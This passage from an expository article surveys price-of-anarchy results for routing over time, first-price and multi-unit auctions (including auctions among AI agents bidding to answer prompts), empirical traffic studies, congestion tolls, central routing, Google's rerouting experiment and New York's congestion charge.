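The counterexample rules out the planned proof but does not show that the PoA can exceed 1.58. For general networks, *Long-term Behavior of Nash Flows over Time with Tolls* (Graf, Ritter and Vargas Koch, 2026) reports bounds only for planners who may adjust some of the capacities. *Network Topology That Excludes Braess's Paradox and Maintains Monotonicity in Flows* (Chen, Deng and Wang, 2026) proves the conjecture for networks in which every junction between the origin and the destination has only one road out, and for chains of such networks. The bound of 1.58 therefore holds on these networks without ramp meters. *On the Price of Anarchy in Packet Routing Games with FIFO* (2025) shows that this bound cannot be lower even for simple chains of parallel roads. Chen, Deng and Wang also prove that their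 networks are exactly the ones in which closing a road can never shorten the longest trip in equilibrium. The conjecture is still open for networks built by repeatedly joining smaller ones end to end or side by side.

All these bounds concern the time at which the last car arrives. Koch and Skutella proved that the PoA has no upper limit if the objective is instead the number of cars that arrive within a fixed time. If cars keep coming at a constant rate that the roads can handle, the queues eventually stop changing. The ratio for the last arrival then approaches 1 as the number of cars grows, so the loss is mainly a problem when the rush hour is limited.

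The bounds also depend on what drivers want and on whether a single driver can affect others. According to *Bicriteria Nash Flows over Time* (2021), neither measure has a bound if drivers weigh the cost of a route as well as arriving by a deadline, even on networks with a simple layout. When drivers are large enough to affect one another individually, equilibria are usually not unique. *Dynamic Atomic Congestion Games* (2016) describes networks with n junctions in which the PoA is n − 1 and the PoS is 1.

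## Auctions with private values

In most of the games so far, players know one another's payoffs, but a bidder in an auction usually knows only their own value for the item. The price of anarchy still applies, but it now compares average welfare at equilibrium with average optimal welfare, both taken over the bidders' possible values.

In a sealed-bid first-price auction, each bidder submits one bid without seeing the others, and the highest bidder wins and pays its own bid. A bidder who values the item at v and wins with a bid of b gains v − b, while losers gain nothing. Each bidder draws its value at random from a distribution that everyone knows, but only that bidder sees the result. A strategy is therefore a rule that turns a value into a bid. The rules form a Bayes-Nash equilibrium if each bidder's rule gives, for every value the bidder might have, a bid that maximizes its expected gain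 against the others' rules.

Social welfare includes the seller's revenue, so the payment only moves money from the winner to the seller. Welfare therefore equals the winner's value, and the optimum is the highest value among the bidders. Results for auctions usually give the share of optimal welfare that every equilibrium reaches at least, so a guarantee of 50 per cent is the same as a price of anarchy of 2.

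### How the wrong bidder can win

A bidder who bids its full value gains nothing by winning, so bidders shade their bids, meaning they bid less than their value. Suppose two bidders have values spread evenly between 0 and 1, and one of them always bids half its value. If the other has value v, a bid of b wins with probability 2b and yields an expected gain of 2b(v − b), which is largest at b = v/2. Both bidding half their value is therefore an equilibrium, and the bidder with the higher value always wins. As Roughgarden, Syrgkanis and Tardos (2016) explain in *The Price of Anarchy in Auctions*, the equilibrium is unique and efficient whenever all bidders draw their values independently from the same distribution.

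Differences between bidders can change this. In an example from 1961 by the economist William Vickrey, bidder 1's value is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and bidder 2's between 0 and 2. In equilibrium they bid

b₁ = (4/(3v₁)) · (1 − √(1 − ¾v₁²)) and b₂ = (4/(3v₂)) · (√(1 + ¾v₂²) − 1).

Bidder 2 faces weaker competition, so it shades its bid more. With a value of 1 it bids 0.43, and it loses if bidder 1 has a value of 0.8 and bids 0.46. The two bids are equal when 1/v₁² − 1/v₂² = ¾. Integrating over the cases between this curve and the line v₁ = v₂ shows that the bidder with the lower value wins one auction in twelve. The two values are usually close in these cases, so expected welfare is still 98.1 per cent of the optimum. This auction has only one equilibrium, so the whole loss comes from incentives.

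### A guarantee of 63 per cent

Few auctions have equilibria that anyone can write down explicitly. Syrgkanis and Tardos (2012), in *Composable and Efficient Mechanisms*, avoid this problem by considering what a bidder could gain from a simple alternative bid. Much the same approach is used in the smoothness proof for games with known payoffs.

Suppose a bidder with value v switches to bidding v/2, and let p be the highest rival bid. If p is below v/2, the bidder wins and gains v/2. Otherwise, the bidder gains at least 0. In either case the gain is at least v/2 − p, which is enough to prove a guarantee of 50 per cent.

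A random bid does better. Let the bidder choose b between 0 and (1 − 1/e)v with density 1/(v − b). This is a valid density because its integral is ln(v/(v/e)) = 1. Higher bids are more likely, which exactly offsets the smaller gain from winning with them. The expected gain is

∫ (v − b) · 1/(v − b) db = (1 − 1/e)v − p,

where b runs from p to (1 − 1/e)v. If p is above that range, the bidder gains 0, which is more than the formula gives.

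In equilibrium, no bidder expects to gain by switching to this random bid. Let V be the highest value and P the winning bid. For the bidder with value V, the highest rival bid is at most P, so the random bid would gain it at least (1 − 1/e)V − P. The others would gain at least 0, since they would never bid above their own value. Averaging over all possible values,

bidders' total gain ≥ (1 − 1/e) · E[V] − E[P].

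The seller receives E[P]. Adding this to both sides shows that welfare is at least 1 − 1/e of the optimum, or about 63 per cent.

The same argument works for other auctions. Syrgkanis and Tardos call an auction (λ, μ)-smooth if such alternative bids always give the bidders a total utility of at least λ times the optimum minus μ times the revenue. Every equilibrium then reaches at least λ/max(1, μ) of the optimum. In an all-pay auction, where losers also pay their bids, λ is ½ and μ is 1, so every equilibrium reaches at least half the optimum.

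### What independent values add

This proof holds even if the bidders' values are correlated, and in that case 63 per cent is the best possible guarantee. For independent values, Jin and Lu (2022) proved in *First Price Auction is 1-1/e^2 Efficient* that the exact figure is 1 − 1/e², or about 86.5 per cent. Earlier work had placed it between 74.3 and 86.9 per cent.

Independence helps because a bidder's own value then contains no information about its rivals. Whatever its value, it faces the same distribution of rival bids. Let Bₖ(b) be the probability that bidder k bids at most b. A bidder with value v maximises v − b times the product of its rivals' Bₖ(b), and setting the derivative to zero gives

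v = b + 1 / Σₖ (Bₖ′(b)/Bₖ(b)),

where the sum runs over the rivals. The distributions of bids therefore determine the values behind them. This let Jin and Lu search over bid distributions instead of over all combinations of values and equilibria. They changed an arbitrary auction step by step, never raising its efficiency ratio, until they reached the worst case.

In that worst case, one large bidder always values the item at 1 and competes with a crowd of small bidders, whose highest value is at most 0.73. The crowd's highest bid is at most b with probability 0.54/(1 − b), for b from 0 to 0.46. Any bid in this range gives the large bidder an expected gain of (1 − b) · 0.54/(1 − b) = 0.54, so it is willing to randomise among these bids. It loses about a third of the time, to a bidder whose value averages 0.59, which lowers welfare to 13.5 per cent below the optimum.

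### The best equilibrium

The same auction also has an equilibrium in which the large bidder always wins, so its loss comes entirely from the choice of equilibrium. However, Jin and Lu show in *The Price of Stability for First Price Auction* (2022) that a small change in the values can remove every equilibrium except one close to the worst. The best equilibrium can therefore be almost as bad as the worst case, so the price of stability for independent values is also 1 − 1/e². For correlated values, both ratios are 1 − 1/e. Helping bidders agree on an equilibrium would not improve the guarantee in either case. A mediator who privately recommends bids could do better, because every first-price auction has a correlated equilibrium with no loss.

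In a second-price auction, the winner pays the second-highest bid. No bidder can do better than to bid its true value, and if all do so, the outcome is optimal. But there are other equilibria. Roughgarden gives the example of two bidders with known values of 1 and 0 who bid 0 and 1. The second bidder wins and pays nothing, and the first would have to pay 1 to win, so neither gains by switching. Welfare is 0, though it could be 1. The price of stability is therefore 1, but the price of anarchy is unbounded unless we assume that bidders never bid above their values.

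### Selling many items

Sellers often run many auctions at the same time. Suppose two bidders each want one of two items, each item is worth 1 to either bidder, and each can bid on only one. If they bid 0 on different items, both win, which is an equilibrium and the optimum. In another equilibrium, each picks an item at random and bids at most x with probability x/(1 − x), for x up to ½. A bid of x then wins with probability

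½ + ½ · x/(1 − x) = 1/(2(1 − x)),

so every bid in this range gains ½. Half the time both choose the same item and the other goes unsold. Welfare is 1.5 out of 2, and with n bidders and n items the share falls towards 63 per cent as n grows.

Syrgkanis and Tardos prove that any number of simultaneous first-price auctions together achieve at least 63 per cent of the best possible total value in equilibrium, provided the items are not complements, such as a left and a right shoe. If the auctions take place one after another and each bidder wants only one item, the guarantee is half as large, about 32 per cent.

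Private values make the proof for several items harder. A bidder's best alternative is to bid on the item it would receive in the optimum, but that item depends on its rivals' values, which it doesn't know. In the proof, the bidder therefore draws imaginary values for its rivals from the known distributions and bids on the item it would receive if those values were real. When values are independent, the imaginary values have the same distribution as the real ones, so the guarantee for known values also holds for private ones.

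Roughgarden reports that simultaneous second-price auctions guarantee half of the optimum if values are independent, each extra item adds less value, and nobody overbids. But if the values are correlated, the guaranteed share shrinks towards zero as the number of items grows.

The welfare guarantee is much stronger when an auction sells many identical units. Hartline, Shah and von Allmen (2026), in *Robust Analysis of First-Price Auctions with Large Supply*, trace the loss to uncertainty about the bid needed to win. A bidder who knew that this bid was p could bid just above it and gain almost v − p, instead of the (1 − 1/e)v − p in the proof. With k units for sale, p is the k-th highest bid, which is almost perfectly predictable when k is large. The guarantee then approaches 100 per cent, provided values are bounded and no range of possible values is too unlikely.

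Hartline and colleagues show that if each bidder comes within ε of its best possible gain, the loss is at most of order ε · log(1/ε). They acknowledge that an older analysis by the economist Jeroen Swinkels gives a slightly sharper limit, of order ε. Their advance is using the smoothness method, which also works for auctions too complex to solve.

### AI agents that bid to answer prompts

In *Price of Anarchy of First-Price Auctions in Agentic Markets* (October 2026), Trivedi, Eisenstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind and Google Research apply these ideas to markets in which AI agents bid for the right to answer a user's prompt. They define an agent's value as the reward it expects for its answer minus the cost of producing it, and they argue that close competition makes a loss of 37 per cent unlikely.

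Let M be the expected highest value, and suppose that at least two agents always value the prompt at αM or more. The winning bid can then never be below αM. If it were, at least one of these agents would sometimes be losing at a price it would gladly beat. Welfare is therefore at least αM, and applying the random-bid argument to the values above this floor secures 63 per cent of the rest. The total guarantee is

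α + (1 − 1/e)(1 − α) = (1 − 1/e) + α/e,

or about 82 per cent for α = 0.5.

Real competition is less reliable, since some prompts suit only one agent. If at least m agents reach the floor with probability 1 − ε, the guarantee becomes

(1 − 1/e) + α · max(0, 1/e − S), where S = [ε^(m−1) · (m − (m − 1)ε)]^(1/m).

The table gives the guarantee when the floor is 90 per cent of M.

| Agents that reach the floor | Always | On 99% of prompts | On 90% of prompts |
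|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 96% | 84% | 63% |
| 4 | 96% | 92% | 74% |
| 16 | 96% | 95% | 84% |

With only two such agents, the floor adds nothing once competition fails on more than about 7 per cent of prompts, however high the floor is.

Trivedi and colleagues tested the theory on EmbedLLM, a dataset with scored answers from 112 language models to more than 30,000 prompts. They estimated values for 110 models from each model's size and its accuracy on similar prompts. The bids came from a program that searched for approximate equilibria, not from the models themselves. Each bid could depend only on the bidder's own value and on which of 20 clusters the prompt belonged to.

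| | Share of optimal welfare |
|---|---|
| Auction, typical equilibrium | 99.2% |
| Auction, equilibrium chosen to be bad | 98.8% |
| Best model for each cluster | 89.4% |
| Best single model | 78.1% |
| Guarantee from the competitive floor | 79.9% |

The comparison with choosing the best model for each cluster favours the auction, because bidders know their value for the individual prompt. The search also started from truthful bids and lowered them, so it may have missed worse equilibria. Still, the auction lost more when competition was weaker, as the theory predicts. It lost 5.1 per cent of the optimum when one strong general model faced three weak or specialised ones, and 0.8 per cent in a similar market with two strong models and two weak ones.

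A platform can create competition by entering its own model and publicly bidding that model's full value. The bound for a reliable floor then holds with α equal to that model's average value divided by M, even if the model does badly on some prompts. Excluding weak models before the auction helped slightly in the simulations, but a strict filter also removed models that would have been best on some prompts. When only the leading model in each cluster could bid, welfare fell to about 91 per cent.

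Trivedi and colleagues also prove that the guarantee approaches 86.5 per cent as bidders' values become independent given the prompt, which all bidders see. In the data, the prompt explained on average 67 per cent of the variation in a model's value, and a rival's value explained only another 5 percentage points. These results are encouraging but not conclusive, because weak correlation does not establish the kind of near-independence that the theorem requires. The estimates also average over similar prompts, which makes the prompt look more informative than it is.

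### Repeated auctions with virtual money

An organisation that would rather not charge for a shared resource, such as laboratory equipment, can give each user a budget of credits and hold a first-price auction for every time slot. The winner loses the credits it bid, and leftover credits are worth nothing at the end. Csóka (2026), in *A 1.283 Price-of-Anarchy Bound for the Repeated Virtual First-Price Auction*, studies this system when values are independent across users and rounds.

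When bidders pay with real money, their values are all in the same currency, so it makes sense to add them. Credits provide no such common unit, so a ratio of sums depends on the units of each user's payoffs, which is the problem described in the first section.

Csóka therefore uses a Pareto comparison. The price of anarchy is at most λ if no allocation would give every user more than λ times its equilibrium payoff. Changing the units of one user's payoff does not affect this bound. Suppose two users have equal budgets, one values every slot at 100 and the other at 1, and each gets half of the slots. The sum of their payoffs is only about half of what it could be, but the Pareto ratio is 1, because no division gives both users more than half of the slots. However, this comparison does not count changes that would help one user a great deal and harm another slightly.

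As the number of rounds grows, the ratio is at most 1.283 in every equilibrium. The proof relies on each user's fair floor, a payoff the user can secure for itself. *Prior-free Collusion-proof Dynamic Mechanisms* (2025) defines this floor as what the user would get from an efficient allocation if everyone's values had the same distribution as its own. For n users with equal budgets, the floor is 1/n of the expected highest of n values drawn from that distribution. With two users and values spread evenly between 0 and 1, it is ⅓ per round, compared with ¼ if a coin flip decides who gets the slot.

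No user accepts less than its floor in equilibrium, and a separate theorem shows that no allocation can give every user more than 1.283 times its floor. For example, suppose one user values every slot at 1, while the other values 38.2 per cent of slots at 1 and the rest at 0. With equal budgets, their floors are 0.5 and 0.309. Giving the second user exactly the slots it wants would yield 0.618 and 0.382, or 1.236 times the floor for both. This gap is not necessarily a loss in equilibrium, because the auction may give users more than their floors.

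A user can secure its floor even if all the others collude. When it loses a round, its opponents' combined budget falls by exactly the winning bid, so colluding does not reduce the credits they need to outbid it. The user must know how its own values are distributed and adjust its bids to its remaining share of the credits, but it need not know anything about the others' values.

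## Measured losses on real roads, and what tolls and rerouting recover

Nobody can observe the best possible traffic pattern in a city, so every estimate of the price of anarchy on real roads depends on a model. An analyst needs a map, a delay function for each road and the number of trips between each pair of places. A computer can then find the equilibrium by minimising the potential function, and the optimum by minimising total travel time. But real drivers may not be in equilibrium, so it helps to split the comparison:

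observed time / optimal time = (observed time / equilibrium time) × (equilibrium time / optimal time).

The price of anarchy is the ratio of equilibrium time to optimal time. The ratio of observed time to equilibrium time reflects drivers who miss their own quickest routes, and it can fall below 1 if their mistakes happen to spread them across the roads. Multiplying the two ratios gives the ratio of observed time to optimal time. Published estimates disagree partly because they measure different parts of this product.

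### Boston, London and New York

Youn, Jeong and Gastner (2007), in *The Price of Anarchy in Transportation Networks*, computed both the equilibrium and the optimum. They took the main roads from Google Maps, which gave 246 one-way links for Boston, and assumed a speed limit of 35 miles an hour and a capacity of about 2,000 cars an hour per lane. For delays they used the BPR function, a standard engineering formula from the US Bureau of Public Roads, with parameters fitted to data:

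travel time = empty-road time × [1 + 0.2 · (traffic/capacity)¹⁰].

Driving a road at capacity takes 20 per cent longer than driving it empty, and at 20 per cent above capacity it takes more than twice as long.

For trips from Harvard Square to Boston Common, the price of anarchy peaks at 1.30, at a traffic volume of 10,000 cars an hour. It reaches 1.24 for drives between two underground stations in London and 1.28 between lower Manhattan and the Queens Midtown Tunnel in New York. These values are far below 3.51, the worst case for polynomial delays of degree 10. A ratio of 1.30 means that optimal routing would cut travel time by 23 per cent (0.30/1.30), not the 30 per cent that Youn and colleagues say drivers waste.

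Closing any one of six streets in Boston, seven in London or twelve in New York would speed up traffic in equilibrium, an example of Braess's paradox. The streets might be different for other trips.

Each calculation has only one origin and one destination, so the model includes no traffic in Boston beyond the 10,000 cars making that trip. The model also lets roads carry more than their capacity, and the high ratios depend on this. In equilibrium, no driver's trip takes longer than the route that would be quickest on empty roads. If every road is within its capacity, that route takes at most 1.2 times its empty-road time. No plan can make the average trip shorter than that empty-road time, so the PoA is at most 1.2. Ratios of 1.24 to 1.30 therefore require some roads to be over capacity. Real roads cannot carry more than their capacity for long, and the excess cars queue, as in the models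 of flows over time.

With the more common BPR parameters, 0.15 and 4, the same argument limits the ratio to 1.15 for roads within capacity. But the ratio has no limit with delays like those of the queueing formula, as the textbook *Transportation Network Analysis, Volume I* (2025) notes, so the choice of delay function can matter as much as the road network.

### Eastern Massachusetts

Zhang, Pourazarm and colleagues (2016), in *The Price of Anarchy in Transportation Networks*, inferred the delay function and the demand from data on the average speed on more than 13,000 road segments for every minute of 2012. They converted speeds into traffic volumes with a simple model of how cars slow down as a road fills. Assuming these volumes were close to an equilibrium, they searched for a delay function under which the volumes would be an equilibrium. They then adjusted the number of trips between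 each pair of places until the model's equilibrium came close to the inferred volumes. Finally, they computed the best routing of those trips.

For evening traffic in April 2012, the price of anarchy averaged about 1.5 on each of three highway networks, the largest with 258 links. On the middle-sized network, it was close to 1 on some days and above 2.2 on others. That network is part of the largest one, but their daily values showed no obvious correlation.

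These figures probably overstate the PoA, which here is the total travel time computed from inferred traffic volumes divided by the optimal total computed from estimated trips. If the estimate misses a tenth of the trips, the optimum is computed for too few cars, and the ratio rises even if every driver takes the socially optimal route. Zhang and colleagues stress that their results are estimates, because the conversion from speeds to volumes and several other steps are approximate.

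One of their own results supports this doubt. They found that central routing would lower travel costs more consistently across the region on a Sunday than on a Wednesday, even though traffic on nearly every road moved at its empty-road speed that Sunday. Without congestion, drivers already on their quickest routes cannot gain much from rerouting, so any large saving that day must come from drivers on slower routes or from errors in the estimates.

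More recent calculations give much smaller losses. *Wardropian Cycles make traffic assignment both optimal and fair by eliminating price-of-anarchy* (2025) uses five standard test networks, including eastern Massachusetts, with trips and delay functions fixed in advance. Equilibrium travel time is between 1 per cent (Anaheim) and 4 per cent (Sioux Falls) above the optimum. The test data may represent lighter traffic than a Boston rush hour, but the gap between at most 4 per cent and about 50 per cent still suggests that much of the larger figure is not a loss from selfish routing.

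### Singapore's students

*How bad is selfish routing in practice?* (Monnot, Benita and Piliouras, 2017) compared the morning journeys of students in Singapore to school with the times that Google Directions gave for the same trips. The students carried sensors that logged their position every 13 seconds. Their total recorded travel time was 1.22 times Google's total for light traffic and 1.11 times its total for heavy traffic. For students who travelled by car, the ratios were 1.94 and 1.40, and for those on public transport, the ratio was about 1.

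Monnot and colleagues call this an empirical price of anarchy, but Google's times are not those of a social optimum. If all of Pigou's drivers take the narrow road, each needs 60 minutes. A navigation service would also report 60 minutes for the quickest route in current traffic, so the ratio would be 1, although the PoA is 4/3. If the service instead reported the time on an empty narrow road, which is zero, the ratio would be infinite. Comparing trips with Google's times in heavy traffic mainly measures how well people choose routes for themselves, while comparing them with its times in light traffic mainly measures congestion.

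A later version, *Routing Games in the Wild* (Monnot, Benita and Piliouras, 2017), compared the travel times of 15,875 students with the time each would have needed on empty roads. It estimated the ratio, which it calls the "stress of catastrophe", at 1.34. No routing plan can make trips faster than they would be on empty roads, so observed travel time was at most 1.34 times the optimum for these trips. The sample has few journeys into the city centre, where many adults work but there are few schools.

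The sensors also provide a rare test of whether traffic is in equilibrium. Among students who used the same means of transport every day, 94 per cent kept to the same route. But among students who travelled from the same neighbourhood to the same school at about the same time and by the same means, those who were not the fastest took a median of 4 minutes 40 seconds longer than the fastest, compared with an average journey of about 29 minutes. In an exact equilibrium, their times would be almost equal. Some of the difference may come from starting points a few hundred metres apart, or from students who preferred a cheaper or more comfortable route.

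Habit can therefore add delay that the PoA does not include. *The impact of digital navigation on travel behaviour* describes a modelling study of the 2016 Olympics in Rio de Janeiro, in which drivers who kept to their usual routes took up to 7 per cent longer than they would have under either selfish or socially optimal routing. Most of the possible time saving came from moving drivers onto their own quickest routes.

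### Why the ratio is close to 1 in light and heavy traffic

The PoA also depends on the amount of traffic. In all three cities that Youn and colleagues studied, it was 1 in light traffic, went up and down at intermediate levels, and returned towards 1 in heavy traffic. Pigou's two roads follow a simpler version of this pattern. Let r be the amount of traffic, which is 1 in the original example.

| Traffic r | Average minutes, equilibrium | Average minutes, optimum | PoA |
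|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 30 | 30 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 45 | 40 | 1.13 |
| 1 | 60 | 45 | 1.33 |
| 2 | 60 | 52.5 | 1.14 |
| 10 | 60 | 58.5 | 1.03 |

In light traffic, the narrow road is so quick that a planner would also send everyone there. In heavy traffic, nearly everyone has to take the wide road, whether drivers choose for themselves or a planner assigns routes. If one unit of traffic is 1,000 cars, drivers at equilibrium waste 250 hours in total at every traffic level from r = 1 upwards, so the ratio falls only because total travel time grows.

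*When is selfish routing bad?* (2017) proves that the PoA tends to 1 in both very light and very heavy traffic on any network whose delays are polynomials. The light-traffic case is easy to see if every road takes some time even when empty. With few enough cars, all delays are within, say, 1 per cent of their empty-road values, so total travel time at equilibrium is at most 1 per cent above the optimum.

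In heavy traffic, the highest power in each delay function dominates. If the delay on every road is close to a multiple of xᵈ, where x is the traffic on that road, each driver experiences about 1/(d + 1) of the total delay they add, including their own. This fraction is the same on every road, so the equilibrium is close to optimal. For the same reason, it is exactly optimal when delays are proportional to traffic. The proof is harder if the powers differ between roads.

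This also holds for some delay functions that are not polynomials. *The Price of Anarchy in Routing Games* (2019) reports a proof for parallel roads in heavy traffic with "regularly varying" delays. For such a delay function c and every t > 0, the ratio c(tx)/c(x) approaches a fixed power of t as x grows.

Without such a condition, the PoA can stay above 1 at every level of traffic, even with a few parallel roads. Suppose that doubling the traffic on any road doubles its delay, but that delays rise unevenly between doublings. When total traffic doubles, the equilibrium and optimal splits between the roads stay the same, so the PoA repeats with every doubling and never converges.

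Traffic can therefore be terrible even when the PoA is close to 1. Monnot and colleagues criticise the ratio because it takes the number of cars as given and so leaves out the loss from too many people driving. Better routing can help most in moderately heavy traffic. In Youn and colleagues' simulations of artificial networks with affine delays, the PoA peaked roughly where the delay from congestion equalled the travel time on an empty road.

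### A toll equal to the delay a driver causes

When a share x of Pigou's drivers use the narrow road, a toll worth x hours of their time makes each of them pay for the delay they cause the others. Travel time and toll on the narrow road then add up to x + x = 2x hours, while the wide road still takes 1 hour with no toll. Drivers switch until the two are equal, at x = 1/2, which is the optimum.

On any road with delay c(x), the toll is x · c′(x). It works on whole networks because it turns the potential function into total travel time:

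∫₀ˣ [c(s) + s · c′(s)] ds = x · c(x).

Drivers who minimise their own time plus toll therefore reach the flow that minimises everyone's total time. This holds only when there are many drivers and each is a tiny share of the traffic. When a few players each control a large share, the same toll can add bad equilibria, as in the three-player example with tolls.

However, the toll alone does not make Pigou's drivers better off. At the optimum, a driver on the narrow road spends 30 minutes and pays a toll equivalent to another 30, while a driver on the wide road spends 60 minutes, so everyone's cost is still 60 minutes. The whole gain is the toll revenue, worth an average of 15 minutes per driver. If the authority returns it in equal shares, everyone's cost falls to 45 minutes. Youn and colleagues cite a general result that, with BPR delays, such tolls do not lower drivers' total costs unless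 the revenue is returned to them.

People also value time differently. With a toll of €10, a driver who values an hour at €40 pays to save 30 minutes, while one who values it at €10 takes the slow road. Whether the toll counts as an improvement depends on how the analyst compares their losses. Shilov and colleagues simulated distance-based tolls on a simplified map of Zurich with 14,178 trips. The toll rate at which inefficiency peaked depended on how they compared losses between groups of travellers. Under one method, tripling a very low rate clearly reduced the price of anarchy.

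### Routing some of the cars centrally

A planner can also reach the optimum without charging anyone, by choosing routes for some of the cars. Suppose a share k ≤ 1/2 of Pigou's drivers follow instructions to take the wide road, and the rest choose for themselves and all stay on the narrow road. The narrow road then takes 1 − k hours, so the average time is (1 − k)² + k hours.

| Share that follows instructions | Minutes for these drivers | Minutes for the others | Average | Share of the possible saving |
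|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 60 | 60 | 0% |
| 10% | 60 | 54 | 54.6 | 36% |
| 25% | 60 | 45 | 48.8 | 75% |
| 50% | 60 | 30 | 45 | 100% |

The first few drivers to move to the wide road save the others the most time. In the original equilibrium both roads take an hour, so a driver who switches loses no time, and each switch saves the other drivers 60 minutes in total.

But other drivers can undo the effect. If traffic doubles, half of it already uses the wide road in equilibrium. Whenever the planner moves a car off the narrow road, a driver from the wide road takes its place. Nothing improves until more than half of all cars follow instructions, and reaching the optimum requires three quarters.

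The controlled drivers also need a reason to accept slower routes, and one way to provide it is to have them take turns. If Pigou's drivers alternate between the two roads from day to day, each averages 45 minutes. *Wardropian Cycles make traffic assignment both optimal and fair by eliminating price-of-anarchy* proposes this for automated cars, which would have to follow instructions even on their slow days. In its simulations, the difference in average travel time between cars making the same trip typically fell to a tenth of its first-day value within two or three weeks.

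Alternatively, a navigation app could count part of the delay that each driver causes. If it adds half of that delay to the travel time of Pigou's narrow road, two thirds of the drivers take that road and the average travel time is 46.7 minutes. This achieves 89 per cent of the possible saving. Çolak, Lima and González (2016), in *Understanding congested travel in urban areas*, used trips inferred from mobile phone data in five cities and similarly found that central routing saves drivers a significant amount of time even with only moderate weight on the social good.

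Savings look larger as a share of the time lost to congestion than as a share of the whole trip. *The Evolution of Eco-routing under Population Growth* (2026) cites modelling from 2016 in which socially optimal routing reduced time losses by 15 to 30 per cent. If congestion accounts for 10 minutes of a 40-minute trip, this saves 1.5 to 3 minutes, for a PoA of only 1.04 to 1.08.

Today's navigation apps mostly look for each driver's quickest route. In simulations of three cities, *Navigation services amplify concentration of traffic and emissions in our cities* (2024) finds that traffic concentrates on fewer roads when many drivers follow an app's advice. In heavy traffic, the apps reduce emissions less as more drivers use them, and can even increase emissions.

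### Google's experiment in ten US cities

Google tested a modest form of central routing in ten large US cities. *The power of collaboration* (Arora and Kreidieh, 2026) describes how Google Maps steered drivers away from about 100 frequently congested road segments in each city, but only where an alternative took a similar time and used similar kinds of road. Under 2 per cent of observed trips received a different recommendation.

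For six months, the normal and the modified routing rules alternated from day to day across each whole city. The rules applied citywide because rerouting some drivers benefits everyone on the roads they avoid, including drivers who don't use the app. Rerouting randomly chosen drivers and comparing them with others on the same day would have missed these benefits.

| Roads | Median increase in speed |
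|---|---|
| Targeted segments | about 2% |
| All affected segments | about 0.35% |
| All affected segments, morning and afternoon peaks | 0.5% |

The affected segments include those that received the diverted traffic, so the gain on the targeted roads did not come just from moving congestion elsewhere. Estimated fuel consumption on the targeted segments fell by 0.5 to 1 per cent. In Atlanta, the new rule moved cars from the central highway onto many roads around the edge of the city, and each of those roads received only a little more traffic.

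A speed gain of 0.35 per cent makes only a tiny difference to a driver, saving about six seconds on a 30-minute trip made entirely on affected roads. But the intervention was also tiny, and it only slightly inconvenienced the rerouted drivers.

The experiment shows that existing traffic could move slightly faster, but not how much faster it would move under the best routing. Google changed the advice on a small share of trips and did not try to compute an optimum. The results also combine the two parts of the observed loss, because some drivers may already have been off their quickest route. Speed is also an imperfect measure, since a diverted driver may go faster but farther.

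Alternating by day also misses slower reactions, such as people deciding to drive more often. Alexandre Bayen, one of the researchers, told SFGate that if such rerouting were too successful, more people would start driving and cancel the gain. "We only operated at the margin," he said (Slashdot, *Why Google Told Drivers to Drive a Longer Way On Purpose*, 2026).

### New York's congestion charge

A toll can keep those extra drivers away. In the 1950s William Vickrey, the economist whose auction example appeared earlier, proposed charging drivers in Manhattan, and New York began to do so in January 2025. Car drivers pay $9 a day to enter Manhattan south of 60th Street at peak hours, which run from 5 am to 9 pm on weekdays and from 9 am to 9 pm at weekends. At other times the charge is $2.25.

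Economists could not tell in advance whether drivers would go around the zone and clog other roads, or leave their cars at home and reduce traffic across the city. *The Network-Wide Effects of Congestion Pricing* (Cook, Kreidieh and colleagues, 2026) measured the result with anonymised Google Maps trips, using other large US cities to estimate how fast New York's traffic would have moved without the charge.

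Inside the zone, speeds rose by 11 per cent. The gain was 15 per cent in the first four months and 10 per cent after that, perhaps because some drivers came back when they noticed the roads were faster. Speeds also rose outside the zone, and Cook and colleagues found little evidence of slower traffic anywhere. The gains outside were largest on roads that many drivers use to reach the zone. Speeds rose by 6.4 per cent on average where at least 80 per cent of drivers also crossed the zone, and by 1 to 1.5 per cent on highways and main roads where at most 20 per cent did.

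| Trips | Increase in average speed |
|---|---|
| Into the zone | 3.7% |
| Within the zone | 4% |
| Out of the zone | 6.2% |
| Entirely outside the zone | 0.4–1.9% |

The charge had no detectable effect on fine-particle pollution, spending in shops and restaurants, or the number of pedestrians in the zone.

This is strong evidence that a toll can speed up a whole network, but an 11 per cent gain does not mean the PoA was 1.11. The charge was a single daily fee for a zone, not a separate toll on each road, so the new traffic pattern is probably not the optimum. More importantly, the PoA compares two ways of routing the same trips, whereas the charge also changed how many trips people made.

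Suppose a city has only one road, whose delay follows the commonly used BPR function, and traffic is 50 per cent above capacity. If a toll keeps 5 per cent of drivers at home, speeds rise by about 9 per cent, but the price of anarchy is exactly 1 before and after the toll because drivers have no other route.

A full account would also have to include the value of the trips people gave up and the charges they paid. Cook and colleagues use a model to bound the total effect on drivers. They find that the small gains on uncharged trips matter most, because there are so many more such trips.
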